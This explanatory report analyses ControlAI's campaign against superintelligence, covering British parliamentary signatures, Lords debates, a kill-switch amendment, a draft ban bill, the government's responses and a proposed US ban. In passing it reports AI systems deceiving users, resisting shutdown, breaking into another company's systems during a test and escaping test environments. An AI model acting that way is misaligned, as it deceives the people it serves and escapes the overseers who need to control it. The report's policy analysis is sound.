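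García Martínez had no contacts in Parliament when she began. She found that lawmakers were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without being programmed to. One interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask what a single parliamentarian could do, and she has since tried to bring up practical next steps much earlier.

She wants a public signature because anyone can check it and other lawmakers can see that a colleague takes the problem seriously. Several MPs and staffers warned ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed.

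### What they signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, three short paragraphs long, begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. It then says that specialised AI of the kind used in science and medicine is good for growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by urging Britain to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

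The statement does not mention a ban or a treaty, so a lawmaker who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign it. Signatories acknowledge what other people have said about extinction, but the only claim they make themselves about superintelligence is that it would threaten security.

Labour had also made the promise in the third paragraph, committing itself to binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. It had still not introduced a bill when the campaign passed 100 names, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to carry out its manifesto. ControlAI itself wants to go further and prohibit superintelligent AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wrote in TIME in September that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

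García Martínez explains the gap by saying that the statement was meant to raise awareness and bring lawmakers together, and that the case for a prohibition came up in later conversations, once they understood the problem better. Some signatories have come to support a prohibition. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for RUSI that it is something "on which all governments should be able to agree", at least in principle.

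Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, told the Lords in January that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, and he listed a ban first among its proposals. His listeners could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that all these parliamentarians had endorsed a ban.

### How many signed, and how fast

lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in British politics, count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, which means about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of those 32 may no longer be lawmakers.

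ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees over this period, and about three of them worked on the British Parliament. They held more than 160 meetings. Of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% later signed the pledge, compared with just over a third in the campaign's first three months.

These figures imply that many people signed without being persuaded at a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings with uncommitted lawmakers, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Most of the others probably came through colleagues, which fits García Martínez's recollection that existing supporters began making introductions once there were 40 or 50 of them.

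She also thinks that support started to grow faster at that point, but the published totals don't show this. ControlAI had more than 20 signatories within three months and passed 100 in December 2025, a year into the campaign, an average of about eight a month. Over the next five months it added about five a month. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Miotti has mentioned more than 130 lawmakers in an online discussion, but he was referring to ControlAI's "campaigns" and may have included other countries.

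A slower pace is not necessarily a bad sign, since the most sympathetic lawmakers presumably signed first and ControlAI was also working on legislation by the spring. But Miotti's case for expansion depends on each signature making the next one easier to get, and so far the British numbers look more like the result of steady work by a small team.

### The comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI ran one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns of its kind in recent British history, and recommend that donors give it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The two disclose all of this and published their work so that others could criticise it, and they give enough detail for a reader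 to redo the sums.

Their headline figure is that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. The next fastest campaign, at 87 a year, was the People's Pledge, launched in 2011 to seek a referendum on leaving the European Union. But those 87 were all MPs, while most of ControlAI's signatories were peers or members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly three a month, compared with seven for the People's Pledge.

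Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, is the closest match to ControlAI in structure, according to lgonza and the co-author. They put its pace at about half of ControlAI's, but with the same adjustment, counting only MPs, the two are level. The table uses their numbers of MPs and staff and covers the campaigns in the study that asked MPs of all parties to sign something.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament | MPs per staff member per year |
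|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The last column is a little unfair to ControlAI because its staff spent much of their time on peers and devolved politicians. If 42% of their effort went to MPs, in line with MPs' share of García Martínez's briefings, ControlAI's figure would be about 27, similar to Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. But García Martínez dates the first requests for signatures to September 2024, three months before the study's count begins. Using her date would lower ControlAI's pace to a little over two MPs a month.

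ControlAI performed about as well as other competent campaigns, which is respectable for an organisation that nobody in Parliament had heard of. lgonza and the co-author also argue that the People's Pledge had far greater resources, but by their own estimate it employed four to six people, fewer than ControlAI. It did have other advantages, including a wealthy chairman and the support of Boris Johnson within ten days of its launch.

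lgonza and the co-author's better argument is that ControlAI's issue was new. Before the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public wanted a referendum. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net-zero target and declared a climate emergency. They could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI by the time ControlAI began. An MP who signed early had no polls or party colleagues to point to, and might have looked eccentric.

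The novelty of the issue probably slowed the campaign at first. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, and she had to explain the whole subject in each meeting, whereas a campaigner for an EU referendum could start with the request. But novelty also had an advantage, because few voters held strong views about superintelligence, so signing was unlikely to lose an MP many votes. Europe, by contrast, had divided the Conservative Party for decades, and in October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their own leadership to vote for a referendum. Signing ControlAI's statement does not seem a bigger commitment than that, although lgonza and the co-author class ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment and the People's Pledge's as "moderate".

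The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth from 2005, is a useful comparison because it made a new demand on a familiar issue: a binding national climate law, which no country then had. The campaign got 64% of MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, the government announced a bill within 18 months of the launch, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. Signing the motion was easy for MPs, but around 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. By comparison, ControlAI's British subscribers had sent about 10,000 emails by May 2026.

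### Whether ignorance was the obstacle

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the Direct Institutional Plan, draws a broader lesson from the signatures about political work, which he divides into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest part, because everybody already cares about staying alive, and most lawmakers had never heard the argument. He thinks most AI policy groups act as though persuasion were the difficult part, so they worry about looking respectable and avoid talking about extinction.

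Alfour also believes others did not try this earlier because people in AI safety kept coming up with clever projects that spared them from saying something alarming in public. He thinks they did this partly because many of them have friends or funders connected to AI companies. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, but 112 lawmakers had signed the pledge by early 2026, and Alfour regards the question as settled.

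He is right that politicians were willing to sign a text that mentions extinction, despite predictions that they wouldn't be. His critics online dispute how much follows from this. One of them counted only 35 MPs among the 112 and looked up what five of those MPs, chosen at random, had said about AI. Only one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on issues such as deepfakes and the environmental impact of data centres. The critic also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion that February asking for tighter rules on chatbots, so some MPs may be happy to sign almost anything critical of AI.

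Five MPs is a tiny sample, and politicians can care about a subject without posting about it. Other readers were more impressed, and one replied that getting even one lawmaker to sign would have seemed difficult not long before. Another critic raised what may be a deeper problem, arguing that information might be enough to get someone to sign a general statement, but a law that stopped companies from making a lot of money would meet organised resistance, and its supporters would need to be convinced of the whole case.

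ControlAI's own figures fit this more cautious view. About half the lawmakers it briefed did not sign, even though they had just heard the argument from professional advocates. Some may have been bound by a party position or wanted time to think. Still, if ignorance had been the main obstacle, a briefing should have removed it. Members of the Lords soon gave a clearer indication of the other obstacles.

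### What a signature predicts

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence, neither of which could end in a vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative signatory, secured the first on 8 January. According to the House of Lords Library, he asked how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" after the head of MI5 had warned of systems that might escape human control. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare.

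According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), twelve peers spoke before the minister replied, and nine of them were on ControlAI's list of supporters as it stood in May. Only two of the nine, Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith, explicitly asked for a prohibition. Fairfax wanted Britain to ban superintelligence domestically and champion an international agreement to do the same. Baroness Kidron was more concerned about the state's dependence on American technology firms, and Baroness Foster brought up talking teddy bears. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, wanted an agreed definition of human-level AI. Several others asked when the government would bring in the legislation it had promised, which the pledge they had signed also called for.

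The second debate was a stricter test because it was about a ban. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour signatory who also thanked ControlAI, asked whether the government planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke besides the minister. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), all four on the May list supported some kind of international halt, but only one of the other six did.

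Most of the five doubters had heard the warning about extinction and took it seriously. They questioned whether a moratorium would work, and repeating the warning would not answer that. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko had discussed the idea with colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and concluded that nobody could enforce it. Lord Patel accepted the danger but thought moratoriums would not work. Lord Markham worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on while Britain held back. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plans to suppress superintelligence at all.

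The debates suggest that signatories tend to have a real interest in the subject and that some will support much more than the statement asks for, though the evidence is only ten speeches by signatories who chose to speak. lgonza and the co-author also count 20 public statements about extinction from superintelligence that resulted from the briefings. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that by September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers were prepared to ask the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill to ban superintelligence. That is about three quarters of the number who had signed the milder statement at Westminster by May, though they were not necessarily the same people.

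Ministers have been much harder to persuade. They answered questions about superintelligence in the Lords four times in under four weeks. On 26 January, a minister replied that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can build it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days later Baroness Lloyd, replying to Hunt, offered no moratorium and would not speculate about legislation. According to Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026), her position was that Britain would protect itself best by becoming a leader in developing and using AI. On 3 February, when Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence might arrive, Lord Leong acknowledged that some experts expect AI to exceed human abilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

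Lloyd had told peers that Britain was committed to "a context-based regulatory approach" in which existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use. In September, Goldsmith asked what discussions the government was having with other countries about international rules for superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeated Lloyd's sentence almost word for word and did not mention superintelligence or any talks about regulating it. By then, Britain had a new prime minister and at least 125 lawmakers had signed a request for binding rules.

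One reason may be that ControlAI and the AI industry have been talking to different people. In official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none.

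The ratio of 530 to one exaggerates the imbalance. More than 50 organisations shared those meetings, an average of about ten each, and many were probably about routine matters such as investment or data centres. ControlAI had also concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings do not appear in the records, and briefed officials in the prime minister's office. lgonza and the co-author make several of these points. But ministers decide whether the government introduces a bill or proposes a treaty, and they control most of Parliament's time for legislation. Backbenchers can embarrass ministers and introduce their own bills, as the signatory Alex Sobel has done with one that ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law.

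Signatories also differ on what would count as success. Berger, whom Ahmed describes as leading the campaign, told him she wanted serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". She thought global regulation must urgently be the goal, but did not mention a ban. A government could do most of what she wants without moving closer to one.

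### Canada and Germany

ControlAI treats Britain as a proof of concept and has taken the method abroad. In March 2026 Andrea Miotti reported that the group had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, up from about 50 two months earlier, with one employee in each country. By May the employee in Canada alone had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, a faster pace than in Britain, where García Martínez took about 17 months to give 140 first briefings. Miotti had predicted something like this, reasoning that new staff inherit a tested presentation and can tell politicians that dozens of their British counterparts have already signed.

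In Canada the briefings led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Alfour and Connor Leahy, a colleague who has since moved to Washington to lead ControlAI's American work, gave evidence to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti did in March. Leahy appeared before a Senate committee in April. Other witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

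Unlike a short debate in the Lords, a committee hearing lets members question witnesses at length and may lead to formal recommendations to the government. However, these witnesses came largely from the organisations that want a ban, so the hearings show that ControlAI can get its case in front of a committee but give much less evidence of whether the committee accepts it.

The German work is at an earlier stage, and in its reports from the first half of 2026 ControlAI measures it by the number of briefings. A briefing is only the second of ControlAI's five stages, and a politician can accept one out of curiosity. lgonza and the co-author see the early results abroad as some evidence that the method works outside Britain, but think it is too soon to compare them with other campaigns.

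Canada may soon provide a better test than Britain has. ControlAI has started a campaign there to prohibit the development of superintelligence, the demand it left out of its British statement.

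## From pledge to legislation in Britain

In its pledge, ControlAI called for binding regulation but did not specify what it should contain. In 2026 the group began giving MPs legal text, first an amendment to a government bill and then a whole bill that would make developing superintelligence a crime.

### An emergency shutdown power

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs led by Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed adding a new clause, NC12. More than ten MPs supported it. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, ControlAI helped to draft the clause.

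ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that NC12 would let a secretary of state order data centres in Britain to shut down as a last resort. ControlAI says the power is for "AI security and operational emergencies", which sounds broad enough to cover both an attack carried out with AI and a system its operators could no longer control. Sobel seems to have had both in mind. He told The Telegraph that coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure were a serious threat, and that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

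The clause would also define superintelligence, which ControlAI thinks no law had done before. It would cover any AI that could by itself endanger national security, get out of human control and "upend international stability". Lawyers could dispute at length what the last condition means. The definition describes what a system could do to a state and makes no comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI kept this approach in its later bill.

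A minister with this power could stop a rogue system in British data centres, but not copies running abroad. The power would still fill a gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten weaknesses in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One was that the government had no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.

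NC12 has not become law. Parliament had still not passed the cyber security bill at the end of November, when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, summarised the bill without mentioning a power to shut down data centres. The one amendment ministers announced that day would commit them to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

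### What the superintelligence bill would do

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step toward an international agreement.

An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with only a title and a short summary, so the details below come from ControlAI's draft. Sobel's bill appears to be the same in substance. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, described the same monitoring, offences and duty to seek a global ban, and the definition of superintelligence it quoted from the bill differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". Stan gives the title as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without "Security".

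ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system can meet this definition even if it performs poorly at unrelated tasks. The definition is easier to meet than MIRI's legal definition, which requires an ability to destroy humanity.

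The definition does not explicitly require the system to act on its own. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems in November, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. If criminals used such a tool to paralyse a ministry, a court might have to decide whether the tool was a superintelligence.

Much of the draft deals with "precursors", the things that would bring a superintelligence closer, because prosecutors could not reasonably wait for one to appear.

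| Precursor | What the draft names | Rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Suppliers keep records and report to the government | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving them | A fine that ministers would set later |
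| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Banned | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

The home secretary would designate the main suppliers of computing power, which would record how much each customer used and, as far as they knew, for what purpose. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The draft has no equivalent of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the treaties by MIRI and Miotti. Better training methods therefore could not make its threshold obsolete, but a developer could not tell from the size of a training run whether it was legal.

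The rules on skills would be the hardest to apply. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. They would also have to explain to Parliament how each precaution is meant to reduce the danger, and review the explanation at least every six months. But a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. ControlAI's draft would therefore require ministers to cover abilities likely to carry over into the dangerous skills. Precautions strict enough to cover those abilities could stop much ordinary work on general-purpose models.

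Under the draft, developers who set out to improve one of these skills would be guilty of facilitating the development of superintelligence, an offence that carries a life sentence. Neither good intentions nor following an industry code would be a defence. A security company might commit this offence if it trained an AI agent to break into networks by itself so that its clients could fix the weaknesses.

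A developer could also commit this offence through recklessness. If its work had materially improved one of the skills, the court would presume there had been a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had failed to consider the risk properly or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

The ban on automated research has an obvious loophole. It applies when an AI system shapes the goals, designs or methods of AI research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore keep its automated researchers if somebody signed off each of those stages. The draft's rules on skills exclude "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its rules on research do not, so an employee who approved AI-written plans with little scrutiny might keep the company within the law.

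Inspectors could enter business premises, test models and forbid the company to watch or record the tests, which would make it harder to prepare a model for later tests. The home secretary could order a company to suspend work that seemed likely to break the law. A separate emergency direction could last six months at a time, and could apply to a developer that had broken no rule if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level. This direction is broader than the power in NC12 because it could target a particular model or line of research as well as the machines. After a conviction for developing superintelligence, the court would normally order the destruction of the model, its code and the relevant hardware.

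Parts of the text need correcting. The clause setting the fine for neglecting precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so as written there would be no such fine.

### The duty to seek a global ban

The offences would apply only to activities carried out wholly or substantially in Britain. London-based Google DeepMind would probably have the most to lose, but it could move the affected work abroad. The business committee points out that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British ban would therefore stop little by itself, and the draft is useful to treaty advocates mainly because of the international duties it would place on the government.

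The home secretary would have to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, with inspections, enforcement and ways to induce other countries to join. Britain would call or co-host a ministerial meeting at least once every six months. An annual report to Parliament would describe progress, and the first would set out the government's negotiating aims and assess the forums where it might pursue them. The draft names the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, as governments to consult. It leaves ministers to decide whether to talk to China.

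Parliament can require a minister to seek a treaty but cannot make other countries sign it. The British ban would come into force three months after the bill became law, whatever they did. Sobel presented this as a matter of national sovereignty. As Pinsent Masons reported, he told MPs that a superintelligence in Britain would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and he borrowed the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU, "take back control". He argued in an article for PoliticsHome that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

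### Where the bill stands

Sobel's bill will almost certainly not become law in its present form. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes in the Commons to argue for a bill. As Parallel Parliament's *Access to Finance for Women in Business* (2025) explains, such a bill has little chance of going further unless the government supports it or nobody objects.

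The next stage is the second reading, a debate on the principle of the bill. The Commons debates private members' bills on a limited number of Fridays, and MPs who have won a ballot go first. When time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by shouting "Object". A July 2025 transcript on Parallel Parliament shows one bill after another blocked this way, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks. A bill with the same name was waiting for its second reading on 13 November 2026.

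Sobel's bill was due for its own second reading that day, but it is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for 13 November. It is also not among the 28 that UK Parliament lists for 4 December. Sobel has probably moved it to a later Friday, as sponsors often do.

The government had declined to back a ban even before Sobel presented the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs who introduce bills without government support often do so to draw attention to an issue. Sobel's bill has already been useful in this way, because it gave ControlAI's supporters something specific to ask for.

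### The letter to Burnham

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to pursue an international agreement in 2027. They wanted Britain to build "a coalition of the willing". According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

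Support at Westminster fell by about a quarter once ControlAI asked for a ban, from the pledge's 93 signatories to about 70 for the letter. The pledge's full total of 125 included signatories from outside Westminster, while the letter came only from MPs and peers.

The two lists overlap at least partly. Goldsmith signed the letter, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names him as a leader of the pledge campaign. Arlene Foster, who also signed the letter, had thanked ControlAI for its support in a Lords debate in January. Sobel wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that he supported the pledge. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the pledge, about three quarters of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster were willing to ask for a ban. If many of the names were new, fewer of the old supporters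 asked for one, but ControlAI had recruited new supporters for a much stronger demand.

### Burnham's change of tone

On 16 July, a minister answering a question in the Lords about AI legislation mentioned a coming "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (UK Parliament). Burnham became prime minister the following week (Cavanaugh and Singer 2026). By October, according to Breese (2026), his government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

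Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

On 30 November, Burnham went much further than his ministers had. He told the Liaison Committee, the committee chairs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

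He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

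The AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Taken literally, the principle that humans must always retain control would forbid anyone to build a system they could not control. Treaty advocates think superintelligence would be such a system, so they could reasonably quote Burnham in support of a ban. But the guardrails are based on the assumption that development will continue under better supervision. The government's announcement does not mention superintelligence or say what should happen if a developer cannot show that it would stay in control.

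It also does not promise to regulate the most powerful models in Britain, which was the only demand in the original pledge. The only legislation it promises is the cyber security bill. The business committee has been more ambitious on both counts. It has recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a "global convention" on AI safety in 2027. A convention is usually a treaty, whereas a compact may be only a political promise.

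### What caused the change

ControlAI wrote the bill, helped write NC12 and published the letter to Burnham. Without the group, Parliament would probably not have had a bill to ban superintelligence in 2026. It is much harder to tell whether the campaign influenced what Burnham said in November.

Burnham's office attributes his view to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) put the institute's concerns to him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the day before he spoke, and he asked them to publish it. On the Saturday he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how fast their own research was progressing. The announcement also cites the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but does not mention ControlAI, Sobel's bill or the letter from MPs and peers.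 Prime ministers seldom credit campaigners, so the omission is weak evidence that the campaign had no influence.

Several incidents that Burnham would have heard about even without ControlAI gave him other reasons to worry. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Pinsent Masons wrote in September that financial regulators around the world had recently issued warnings about frontier AI, after AI companies and the AI Security Institute disclosed things models had done without being told to. The business committee cited agents that had escaped from test environments and got into government systems.

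In September the joint committee on human rights added to the pressure by demanding a comprehensive AI law with a new system of oversight, as The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reported. It and a committee worried about business had both concluded that the existing law was inadequate, a conclusion that didn't require support for a ban on superintelligence.

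The security services' role is harder to separate from the campaign's. MI5 issued its own warning about systems that escape human control, but ControlAI helped Lord Fairfax put it to a minister in January. MI5 raised AI again in its annual update in October, and the business committee cited MI5's comments on hostile groups' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.

The change of prime minister must have mattered too. Sobel credits the new government with raising AI policy to cabinet level. But Burnham's government rejected the bill in September, and its written answer to Goldsmith that month repeated the previous government's position almost word for word. The government was only two months old, so it may not have got round to changing the policy.

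The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement on AI, eleven weeks after the letter asked him to in September. But Britain was due to take the presidency anyway and needed an agenda for it. The G20 was also an obvious choice for anybody who wanted Britain to lead an international agreement in 2027, and the business committee thought of it too.

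The incidents and the warnings from companies and officials probably explain most of the timing, but the campaign may have influenced how politicians understood them. Without the earlier briefings, more MPs might have treated an escaped AI agent as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. By November well over a hundred lawmakers had signed a statement about superintelligence, so Burnham risked less ridicule than a prime minister would have two years earlier. However, this is a guess about what politicians would otherwise have thought, and it is just as plausible that the incidents would have had the same effect without the campaign.

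Government papers could answer part of the question. If officials had proposed an AI agreement at the G20 before 11 September, they cannot have got the idea from the letter, though they might have got it from earlier lobbying. Records of who met Burnham's advisers between July and November would help, and so would any briefing note on the letter or the bill.

ControlAI could provide a better test of its effect on Parliament, because it knows which lawmakers it briefed and when. Researchers could compare how often MPs raised the loss of control over AI before and after their briefings, and before and after the July incident. If MPs who had never met ControlAI began to raise the subject after July as often as those it had briefed, the incident probably caused most of the increase. Politicians who accept a briefing may already be more interested than their colleagues, so it would be fairer to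 compare those whom ControlAI briefed early with those it briefed later.

A rougher comparison is with other countries, whose leaders read about the same incidents and could hear the same warnings from AI companies. If leaders in countries with no comparable campaign start to speak as Burnham did, ControlAI deserves less of the credit. Canada and Germany would be poor choices, since ControlAI has been briefing their lawmakers too.

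The wording of the Manchester Compact may be another clue. Incident reporting and independent tests would be as consistent with the business committee's recommendations as with ControlAI's requests. Limits on automated AI research, or a commitment to negotiate a prohibition, would be much closer to ControlAI's draft. The standards the AI Security Institute publishes before the Miami meeting should give the first indication.

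## The campaign in the United States Congress

Most of the companies that lead AI development are American, so a British ban would not cover them, but an Act of Congress could bind them directly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who has twice run for president, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, halt the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

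News reports disagree about when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, but 23 September is a better date than 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Common Dreams both say they introduced it on 3 September. But that day's announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors published the text on 23 September, which Stan's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026) also gives as the date of introduction. The formal filing may have come slightly later, since Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described the bill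 that afternoon as "as-yet unnumbered".

### What the bill would do

The pause would begin immediately and cover any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a company with 100,000 H100s would reach it in about 28 hours, and a company with 1,000 would need almost four months. The pause would therefore stop the leading companies' next models but still allow a good deal of smaller work.

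As Stan explains, the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a long time. Even the Department of Education, which Congress assembled largely from existing offices, opened more than six months after President Carter signed the law creating it, and federal agencies often need a year or more to write a major rule. The president could also shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

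After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, it would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department. In a one-page summary from 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar add that officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous abilities, and would supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

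People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The British bill provides for life imprisonment. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves the company.

The international part is less detailed than its British counterpart. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue agreements banning superintelligence, and the summary mentions coordination with allies and export controls. The United States has much more to bargain with than Britain because an American company designs nearly all the chips. But presidents run American diplomacy, so Congress could make a worldwide ban official policy and the president could still decline to negotiate one. A treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds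 of the senators voting.

### Whether the ban would cover models already in use

Sanders describes superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. His bill's definition is broader. Under the summary that Sanders and Casar gave on 3 September, a system would have to meet only one of two tests. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

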